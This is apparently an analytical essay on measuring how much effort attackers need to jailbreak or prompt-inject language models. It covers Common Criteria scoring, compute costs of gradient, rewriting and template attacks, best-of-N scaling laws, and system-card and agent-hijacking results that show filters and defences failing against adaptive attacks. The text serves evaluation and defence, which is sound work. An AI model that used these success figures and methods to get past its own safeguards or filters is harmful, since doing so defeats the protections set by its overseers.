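All of these figures are judgements, and in at least one study, judgements of this kind were far from the observed result. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) surveyed fifteen participants in Baltic Cyber Shield, an exercise in which a red team of sixteen attacked networks that six other teams defended. Before the exercise, the participants estimated how often an attempt to run the attacker's own code on a remote machine would succeed under eight sets of conditions.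 For the one set that the researchers could compare with the exercise's results, a model fitted to the participants' answers predicted a success rate of about 80%. The attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33%.

Individual answers for that case ranged from 50% to 99%. The closest answer came from a respondent with 13 years of experience who rated their own expertise at three out of five, and many respondents with stronger credentials did worse. Holm and colleagues conclude that analysts should give more weight to the more competent experts, and suggest Cooke's model as one way to do it. This seems right as a general rule, but it could not have made the estimate accurate here, because a weighted average can't fall below the lowest answer, which was 50%.

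Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire's wording, which didn't define an "attack" very precisely. Some participants may have pictured a series of attempts with different settings. If so, they underestimated the attackers, who broke into every studied system at least once. The attackers' success rate also varied from 5.6% on one type of machine to 77.8% on another, even though the machines looked similar on the three factors in the survey. Even an expert who knew a lot about hacking could be badly wrong if they pictured the wrong machine.

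### Points instead of a panel

Certification laboratories can't convene a scored panel for every product. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls, the laboratories add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it and equipment that an attacker needs. The total is the "attack potential" required for the attack.

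The points below come from version 3.1 of the Common Criteria evaluation methodology. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), replaced that version and has a 263-page document of corrections, Common Criteria (2025). Anyone rating a real product should use the points from the current edition and its corrections.

| Factor | Points in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
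| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0–9 is "Basic", 10–13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14–19 "Moderate", 20–24 "High", and anything more is beyond High.

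Suppose an expert needs one month to get past the chemistry filter, using public information, an ordinary account and a normal computer. The score is 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. If the same attack takes three months, the score is 10 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 17, which is Moderate. The table was not designed for chatbots, so these scores only illustrate the method. An evaluator makes five small judgements instead of one large one, and a colleague who disagrees can point to the factor they would change.

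Small disagreements can still change the rating. If the time estimate were two weeks instead of a month, the total would be 9 and the rating Basic. The rating would also be Basic if the attacker were classed as only "proficient", which would bring the total to 8. Experts now use their judgement to choose categories, and near a boundary that judgement matters as much as before.

Adding the points also assumes that one resource can replace another at a fixed rate. In the chemistry example, an expert who needs two months and a layman who needs four both score 14. This assumption may be reasonable for a burglar with a drill, but it is doubtful for a jailbreak, because a person who doesn't understand why their attempts fail may get no closer with two more months. *RMF* (2024), a method for measuring the risk to systems that use machine learning, tested on self-driving vehicles, avoids the problem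 by not adding the values. It found that no single value could represent the attacker's effort and left the user with four to interpret separately. This is more faithful to the evidence, but it leaves the company without a single number to compare with a pass mark.

Publishing an attack changes its score the most. Once somebody posts the expert's jailbreak, a layman can use it within a day, and the score drops from 11 to 1 without any change to the filter. Smartcard evaluators already handle a similar problem by scoring the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it. An AI version would need the same separation, and it would probably need new factors too. The general table omits the number of queries, the computation and the chance that an attack fails, all of which matter a great deal for a chatbot. ENISA's European certification guidance, *Application of Attack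 Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), sets a precedent for adding factors, since it counts access to sample devices as a separate factor.

Some groups have begun to use similar scales for AI. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a guide by the French industry bodies Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, covers both predictive and generative systems. It includes an indicator of how technically easy an attack is, whose components (time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access) correspond closely to the five factors in Common Criteria. Certification laboratories and AI testers could therefore learn from each other, but points calibrated on smartcards and firewalls may not suit language models.

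### Errors that a larger panel does not remove

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate close to it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the DeepMind survey, the risk was greatest for the six attacks with one estimator, because the second expert reacted to the first expert's figures. A separate estimate made before seeing those figures would have been more informative. AI testers have only a few published numbers to start from, such as UK AISI's seven hours or the novice's $30,000, and an expert who has read them can't forget them. Analysts can reduce the effect by asking why an attack might take very little or very great effort before they ask for a number, and by asking for low and high estimates before a middle one.

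Experts who share a background tend to make the same mistakes. All ten in the DeepMind survey worked at Google and imagined a typical Google specialist doing the work. That made their answers comparable, but a criminal group may find some phases much easier than a Google employee would, and others much harder. Hiring more people from the same place helps surprisingly little. If $n$ experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

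$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even an infinite number would be worth only two. An eleventh colleague would add almost nothing. A former fraudster, or a moderator of a forum where people trade jailbreaks, could add a lot, provided their errors are different.

The participants at Baltic Cyber Shield probably shared an error, since all fifteen answers were above the observed rate. Their answers also agreed fairly well, with a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points in the case the researchers could check, but the prediction missed by 47 points. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy in this case, although Holm and colleagues treat it as a sign of expertise.

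Experts also learn from a small and unusual set of attacks. The thirteen cases in the DeepMind survey all had, or could have had, very serious consequences, and investigators had worked out what the attackers did. Attacks that failed, went unnoticed or did modest damage weren't eligible. That was sensible for a study of severe harm, but experts can learn little from these cases about how much effort attackers usually put in before they give up. The literature on attacks against machine learning doesn't provide this information either. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on technical robustness and overlooking whether an attack is feasible in a real deployment.

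Records of real attackers' work are rare, but RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) drew on the files of a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. According to slides from the Black Hat security conference, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the data covered 207 vulnerabilities and their exploits over 14 years, with the dates of discovery and of exploit development. RAND used these records to examine the labour time needed to create an exploit, among other things, and offered the findings as a supplement to expert opinion. One group's files can't represent all attackers, and RAND treated this group as a stand-in for a nation-state. But even a modest record like this would let an analyst check a panel's estimates or write realistic calibration questions. An equivalent for AI would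 be a log of many jailbreak attempts, including the abandoned ones.

### Estimates that go out of date

The experts in the DeepMind survey assumed an attacker without AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this assumption to get a baseline for measuring what AI changes. They expect AI's main effect to be a "cost collapse" in attack phases that used to require scarce skill or a lot of time. A test budget taken directly from such figures would therefore represent attackers from before AI tools were available.

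A rough calculation shows how uneven the effect can be. If the survey's average shares described a single attack and AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90%, the whole attack would become only about a third cheaper, because the other phases would cost as much as before. Weaponization would fall to about 5% of the new total and stop being a bottleneck under the 10% rule. Exploitation would rise to about 15% and delivery to about 12%, so both would become bottlenecks although neither had become any harder. An expert who relied on memory of which phase used to be expensive would therefore misidentify the bottlenecks.

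Rodriguez and colleagues propose handling this the way statisticians handle inflation. They would keep a basket of typical attacks, measure how much each new AI model reduces the cost of each phase, and update the basket as attackers change their habits. In their first measurement, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including 40% of those on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. They judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That was a reasonable conclusion about one model in early 2025, but it already looks too old for a company to use in setting a budget at the end of 2026.

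Attacks on AI systems have also become easier to automate. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that plans and runs tests from plain-language instructions. They work for the company that makes the agent, and report that work which used to take weeks now takes hours. Most of the time saved is in assembling known techniques into a working test, so the search for a new kind of weakness may not be any faster. But many attackers rely on known techniques, and assembling them may be most of their work. If an agent released by somebody else let a proficient person do in a day what took the expert a month in the Common Criteria example, the score would fall from 11 to 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4, and the filter's rating would drop from Enhanced-Basic to Basic.

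Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, try to build this kind of change into the score. Their method rates how much effort an attacker would need to use AI at each of four steps of an attack on ordinary software, from reconnaissance to exploitation. A step scores 0 if a ready-made AI tool exists, 1 if the attacker would have to train a model but suitable data are available, 2 if the attacker could generate the data automatically, and 3 if none of these is true. The scores come from yes-or-no questions, which Mehra and colleagues prefer to ratings of "low, medium or high" because they leave less room for opinion. It is also easy to see when a score is out of date, because a new ready-made tool changes a 3 to a 0.

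The way Mehra and colleagues combine the steps is less convincing. By default, the overall score is the lowest of the four step scores, because they reason that if AI makes one step easy, the whole vulnerability is exposed. But an attacker has to complete every step. If a free tool handles reconnaissance and the exploit still takes an expert two months, the overall score is 0 despite those two months of work. The DeepMind approach, which looks for the steps that take the most resources, seems a better basis for a budget. Mehra and colleagues also allow a weighted average, and they say that their design choices still need to be tested empirically.

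Estimates can also become too low when safeguards improve, as they did between the two models that UK AISI timed. Attack tools and defences both change, so an expert who follows only one can misjudge whether the effort an attack needs has risen or fallen, and by how much. A budget therefore needs a date, a list of the tools the experts assumed the attacker would have, and some events that would call for a new estimate, such as the release of a much stronger agent or a major change to the filter.

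Automation also makes an hour of effort harder to define. The graduate's forty hours originally meant forty hours of typing and thinking, but a graduate who supervises an agent could get hundreds of hours of attempts out of one weekend, limited mainly by the $500. By Timm and colleagues' figures, $500 would pay for about eight universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, provided the graduate already had a toolkit like FAR.AI's. If experts estimate human hours and machine spending separately, the company can update the spending estimate when prices fall without asking the panel to start again.

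## Measuring effort and how success grows with it

Suppose the chemistry company's red team gets past the filter with help from a second language model that rewrites its messages. The attack might take six hours, 900 messages, $40 in fees and three quadrillion arithmetic operations. A budget usually limits only one or two of these. A forty-hour limit would have allowed this attack, but a 500-message limit would have stopped it. Testers therefore have to choose a unit as well as a number. They also need to know how quickly success grows as the attacker's effort increases, because otherwise they can infer little about other budgets from a result at one.

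### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | A person's work on an unfamiliar problem | Skill, earlier time spent building tools, and programs that work in parallel |
| Dollars | Anything with a market price, such as model access or rented processors | Unpaid time, tools the attacker already owns, and the risk of arrest |
| Queries | How often the attacker has to contact the system | The work behind each query, and the trouble of replacing a suspended account |
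| Computation | The work of an automated attack, on any hardware | Human work, and so most of the effort behind a handwritten jailbreak |

Development work is easy to overlook. FAR.AI's dollar figures, for example, exclude most of it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing language models, counts queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and separates the effort of finding an attack text from the effort of collecting answers with it. A gradient attack uses the model's internal computations to search for text that breaks it, and nearly all the effort goes into that search. Best-of-N, which repeatedly sends a request with small random changes, needs almost no preparation but a great many answers. A single total therefore can't describe the effort of both the person who finds a reusable jailbreak and the people who use it later.

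Attackers also have to find out whether an attack worked. In most tests a judge, usually another language model, scores every answer, so the attacker doesn't have to. A chemistry graduate might recognise a sound route to a toxic gas, while a novice given a wrong but confidently worded recipe may not notice the error until the experiment fails. None of the four units includes the effort of checking unless testers decide to count it.

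Measured effort also depends on the quality of the attacker's code. Language models split text into fragments called tokens, and some token sequences don't correspond to anything a user could type. *AdversariaLLM* reports that common tools wasted part of their search on such sequences. Fixing this and similar errors raised the success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model, requests and attack method. A company that had used the older tools would have overestimated how much computation the attack needs.

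### From ciphers to chatbots

The work factor, an idea from cryptography, measures an attacker's effort in computation. If a cipher has no known weakness, the attacker has to try keys one at a time. A 56-bit key has $2^{56}$ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and on average the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second would need about ten hours. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need more than five billion billion years. Each extra bit doubles the work factor, so designers can choose it in advance.

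Developers of language models have no setting like key length that determines how much effort an attack takes, so they train a model, attack it and measure the effort. A cipher's work factor also assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. For a widely used cipher, that assumption has held through decades of attempts to find one, while a new chatbot may have been tested for only a few weeks.

*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a 2024 workshop talk, applied limits of this kind to jailbreaks. It capped the attacker's total computation and required the attack text to look reasonably natural, which rules out the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. Even the best attacks, carefully adapted to these limits, struggled to succeed more than 40% of the time against safety-trained models, although the same methods largely succeed in their original settings. The talk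 concluded that chatbots were less vulnerable than people had believed. That follows only for attackers who face both limits, and someone running a downloaded model without a filter doesn't need to make the attack text look natural.

### Counting an attack's operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues offer the most detailed method for measuring jailbreaks by computation. It starts from a standard approximation. When a language model processes text, each of its parameters, or weights, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens therefore performs about

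$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. For a seven-billion-parameter model that writes a 250-token answer, this comes to 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. The count is the same on any processor, and anyone who knows the price of processor time can convert it roughly into dollars.

The team compared three attacks, with up to ten steps per request. The cheapest picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random, such as a role-play or an encoding. Each step costs one answer from the target and one check by a judge model. The rewriting attack, known as PAIR, adds a second language model that revises the request after each failure, so each step also includes that model's computation. The gradient attack, known as GCG, attaches a short string to the request and keeps changing it. At every step it tries 128 versions of the string and computes gradients, which the team counts as another three passes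 through the model. With a 100-token text and seven billion parameters, the search alone costs

$$(128 + 3) \times 2 \times 7\text{ billion} \times 100 \approx 183 \text{ TFLOPs}$$

per step, about fifty times as much as generating an answer.

The team compares the attacks using "risk-compute curves", which show the average computation used per request and the share of requests broken at each limit on the number of steps. The "compute to 50% risk" is the average computation at the lowest limit that breaks at least half of the requests. If ten steps aren't enough, it is recorded as infinite. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was 22.8 TFLOPs for templates, 38.9 for rewriting and 399.7 for the gradient attack. The gradient attack also broke fewer requests within ten steps, 73% against 97% and 94% for the other two. A compute budget based on the gradient attack would therefore be more than seventeen times what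 an attacker using templates needs.

None of these attacks is expensive in absolute terms, though. A full gradient run on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one processor, or about one to three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most five cents. Ehghaghi's team argues that defenders should make attacks costly enough to deter people, and by that standard every model in the study failed against at least one attack. Measuring computation helps rank attacks and models, but the amounts here are far too small to deter anyone who has the software and knows how to run it.

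The published totals also raise a question about how much compute judging takes. The judge has eight billion parameters and, according to the paper, an input of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, so one check should take about 32 TFLOPs. That is more than the 22.8 TFLOPs reported for the whole template attack. The totals make more sense if a check took about 8 TFLOPs. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, uses only about 0.25 TFLOPs per answer, so the judge must account for nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for templates on that model. A human attacker could read the answer and would not need a judge model.

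This affects one of the paper's main findings. Between the half-billion and seven-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for templates, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects much better against gradient attacks than against templates. Part of the difference comes from how compute is counted. Each pass through the larger model takes about fifteen times as much compute, which dominates the gradient attack's total, while the judge's fixed compute hides most of the same increase in the template attack. The success rates support the conclusion more directly, falling from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and only from 99% to 94% for templates.

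### When safety training helps against one attack and not another

The same study tested Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, before and after extra safety training.

| Attack | Requests broken within ten steps, before | After | Compute to 50% risk, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs |
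| Gradient | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 TFLOPs |

A company that tested only with the rewriting attack would conclude that the training worked, while one that tested only with the gradient attack would conclude that the training had made the model less safe. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack finds strings unlike anything the model saw. That would explain why the training didn't help against gradient attacks, but not why the model became easier to break.

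The attacker's access determines which result matters. Customers of a hosted chatbot can't compute gradients on it, so for most of them the safety-trained version is harder to break. People who download the model can, but they can also retrain it cheaply until it stops refusing, so the gradient result may not change much for them either. With very little computation, though, the rewriting attack did better against the safety-trained version, and the order switched only as the attacker used more.

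Averages over all requests can mislead in the same way. After the safety training, the compute needed to reach 50% risk under the template attack differed about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment among the best protected and hacking among the worst. The chemistry company would need the figure for chemical weapons. It would also need to test the version it plans to release, because resistance to attack can change during training. For Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training, the template attack needed 52.4 TFLOPs after the first round of instruction training but 25.7 after the last.

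### Trying again

Many attackers don't refine anything and simply try again, because a language model can give different answers to the same message. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts delays an attacker with a simple program by only a few minutes.

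A defence can also be described by the average number of attempts per success, $1/p$. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) judge their defence against multi-message jailbreaks partly by how much effort each success takes. The defence cut the average success rate across seven attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. If every run of an attack took the same effort, the attacker would need about seven runs per success instead of 1.3.

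Account suspensions change the calculation. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of success, and each failed one has a 5% chance of getting the account suspended. The chance that an account succeeds before its suspension is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

so the attacker needs about six accounts on average. The expected number of messages is still 100, exactly as it would be without suspensions. A budget of 100 messages would treat the two situations as identical, even though opening six accounts under different names may be the hardest part of the job.

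### Requests that are much harder than others

The formula also assumes that $p$ is the same for every request. Suppose instead that a test contains four equal groups of requests, with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. The average rate is about 2.8%, but using that average in the formula gives badly wrong answers.

| Attempts per request | Formula with the average rate | True share of requests broken |
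|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 90.8% |

The easy requests break early, and further attempts on them add nothing. After that, progress depends on the hard ones, and each tenfold increase in attempts breaks only about another quarter of the requests. Whenever success rates differ between requests, applying the formula to the average rate overstates success after repeated attempts.

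Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from attacks on several commercial models with 159 harmful requests. For each single request, success grew with repeated attempts just as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it grew much more slowly and followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

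where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between models. They proved that a power law like this appears only if the test includes enough requests with success rates close to zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits the explanation. Every request broke within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. A flattening curve is therefore no sign that a model gets better at resisting as the attack goes on. It means that the remaining requests were harder from the start.

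### Forecasting from a small budget

Making 1,000 attempts at every request costs ten times as much as making 100, so testers would like to run the smaller test and forecast the results of the larger one. Estimating each request's success rate separately and putting each estimate into the formula avoids the error from averaging, but introduces an error in the opposite direction.

If a request breaks at least once in 100 attempts, its estimated rate is at least 1%, and the formula predicts that it will almost certainly break in 1,000; otherwise its estimated rate is zero, and the formula predicts that it will never break. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the share of requests that broke in the first 100. In the example with four groups, the forecast is 43.5%, but the true share is 68.2%. The forecast is too low because some requests that don't break in 100 attempts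 would break in 1,000. A request with a true rate of 0.3%, for example, has a 74% chance of not breaking in 100 attempts but only a 5% chance of not breaking in 1,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by estimating how the rates vary across all the requests together. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, and fit its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the results of the small test. If $S_n$ is the share of requests that broke within $n$ attempts, their preferred forecast for a larger number $N$ is

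$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If half the requests broke within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 is 75%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, which means that more of the requests are very hard, it is 60%. (One passage in the paper describes a small $\alpha$ as a sign of fast growth, but the formula implies the reverse.)

The team checked this on 159 requests, with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. Forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 missed by an average of 12.04 percentage points with the request-by-request method and 1.66 with the team's beta method. The beta method did worst on GPT-4.1-mini under an attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization. Both methods underestimated the true success rate of 88.6% in that case, with the beta method forecasting 82.5% and the request-by-request method 67.0%.

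The method can also estimate the budget an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. For three combinations of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to break 95% of requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These errors of up to 19% are small compared with experts' disagreements about what a criminal would spend.

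Which attack works best can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the random alterations did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that jailbreaks other models. By 15 attempts they had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Testers who choose an attack from single-attempt results could easily pick the wrong one to represent an attacker who tries many times.

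All of this works only if a beta distribution describes the requests' success rates reasonably well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of best-of-N jailbreaks, found some requests that broke on nearly every attempt, others that broke rarely, and a large share that never broke in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution couldn't fit these results. The study added a separate group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero, but the resulting mixture still fitted the data badly, and the study's extrapolation relied on it.

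Including such a group, whose requests have a rate of zero and never break, makes a large difference to long forecasts, because under a beta distribution every request eventually breaks. The small test can't show which assumption is right, since 100 straight failures are compatible with any rate up to about 3%. Someone has to judge whether a request that has never broken is impossible to break or only difficult. A wrong judgement may not matter much in a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, but it could decide the result of a forecast to a million.

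### Repeating an attack or writing a new one

An attacker with time to spare can repeat an old attack or write a new one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of both. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published the results in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Agent hijacking is a prompt injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The tests used an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings such as an office and a bank.

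A red team that included UK AISI staff wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured success on the others, so that the result wouldn't just reflect the tasks they had practised on. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings, although the team hadn't designed them for those.

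CAISI tested the effect of repeated attempts on five malicious tasks, including running a harmful program, forwarding a security code and stealing files for ransom. One attempt at each succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised this to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, so at least one task must have been far harder than the average suggests. A hard task can still be important, as large-scale data theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the harmless email that was also among the five.

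Writing new attacks added 70 percentage points to the success rate and repetition added 23, but these figures aren't enough to tell which is the better use of an attacker's time. The repeated attacks started from a much higher success rate and had less room to improve. CAISI also doesn't report how many hours the red team spent on the new attacks, and repeating an attack 25 times takes very little effort when a program does it.

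### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card, but few cards show how attackers' success rates grow with repeated attempts. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta published no figures by number of attempts.

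Anthropic's results show that success can grow quickly with more attempts, though more slowly than the simple formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 when the model operated a graphical interface. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so the change of setting made more difference than the increase from one attempt to 200.

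Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 often gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Comparing the two is a direct check of the formula. The Claude figures below are for models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Formula's prediction | Actual success |
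|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks from a competition | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |

The computer-use result is the clearest example of uneven difficulty. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in thirteen worked. The coding and computer-use tests have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the attacker found a way into a third of the coding scenarios and only one computer-use scenario. Uneven difficulty may not fully explain the gap, because attempts that share an idea tend to fail together.

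The two rates can move in opposite directions. In the coding test, adding a detector for injected instructions cut successful attempts on Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences this small could be due to chance. Still, a developer that reported only one rate could have presented the result as a slight improvement or a slight decline, depending on which it chose.

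Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the models Anthropic tested on a fixed set of attacks from a competition, at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% for 15 attempts. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were static, so these figures measure what persistence achieves with old attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

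OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 gives only an average success rate per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. An average like this shows almost nothing about the effect of repeated attempts. If every scenario has the same 3.77% rate, 15 independent attempts will succeed 44% of the time. If the attack always works in 3.77% of scenarios and never in the rest, 15 attempts will do no better than one. Luna did best of the three in OpenAI's tests but worst in Anthropic's, where 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol. The two companies used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not be the cause of the change in ranking.

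The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how the attack reaches its target. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good when an attacker keeps emailing one company's assistant. It is weaker for instructions hidden on a public web page, where every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt without further effort. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 will obey. The relevant number of attempts is then the number of agents that read the page, which depends on the page's popularity rather than the attacker's persistence.

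Even a very large number of attempts covers only the attacks that the testers thought to include. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in its coding tool. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of that kind would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario were near-copies, the limit would be closer to 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote a new attack, which started with a request to summarise a web page and ended with the tool running a file he had planted. It worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

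## Choosing which attacks to run

The chemistry company's testers are limited to 40 hours and $500, but someone still has to choose which attacks they try. They could leave out something as important as an attack like Rehberger's, which the firm that ran the 72 scenarios had not included.

Testers can reuse published attacks, run a standard attack algorithm, design an attack for the company's filter, or combine several of these. Reusing published attacks takes almost no effort, and it lets the company compare its filter with others on identical attacks. But developers can train their systems on the same attacks, so a low success rate may only show that the system blocks those particular attacks.

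Someone has to choose the settings for an algorithm that generates new attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that GCG, the gradient attack, normally uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce one short string. Ehghaghi and colleagues limited it to 1,280 versions, 0.5% as many.

A tester designs an attack by studying the target and looking for its particular weakness, as the red team in the US agent hijacking tests did. This takes time and skilled people, and another team might find a better attack or none.

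### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues mostly used existing ideas for attacks and put their effort into adapting them to each defence. They had four kinds:

- The gradient attack is GCG.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It repeats this 32 times for each example, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The attacking model also receives the part of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works.
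- In the search attack, a language model writes variations on earlier attempts and another model scores them from 1 to 10. The promising ones go into later rounds, up to a limit of 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The success rates below are for the automated attacks. Those for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters come from tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

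| Type of defence | Defence | Attacks used | Automated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting | Search, people | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search, people | 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning, gradient | 98%, 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Search, people | 96% |
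| Filters | Protect AI | Search, people | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Search, people | 94% |
| | Model Armor | Search, people | 90% |
| | PIGuard | Search, people | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | Search, people | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The original tests had mostly given figures near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign on the static attacks in AgentDojo. The US tests also used AgentDojo, which is a set of simulated settings.

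The results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show how much attack success can depend on the model behind the defence. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Each cell gives the success rate of a static attack, then that of the search attack.

| Underlying model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
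|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
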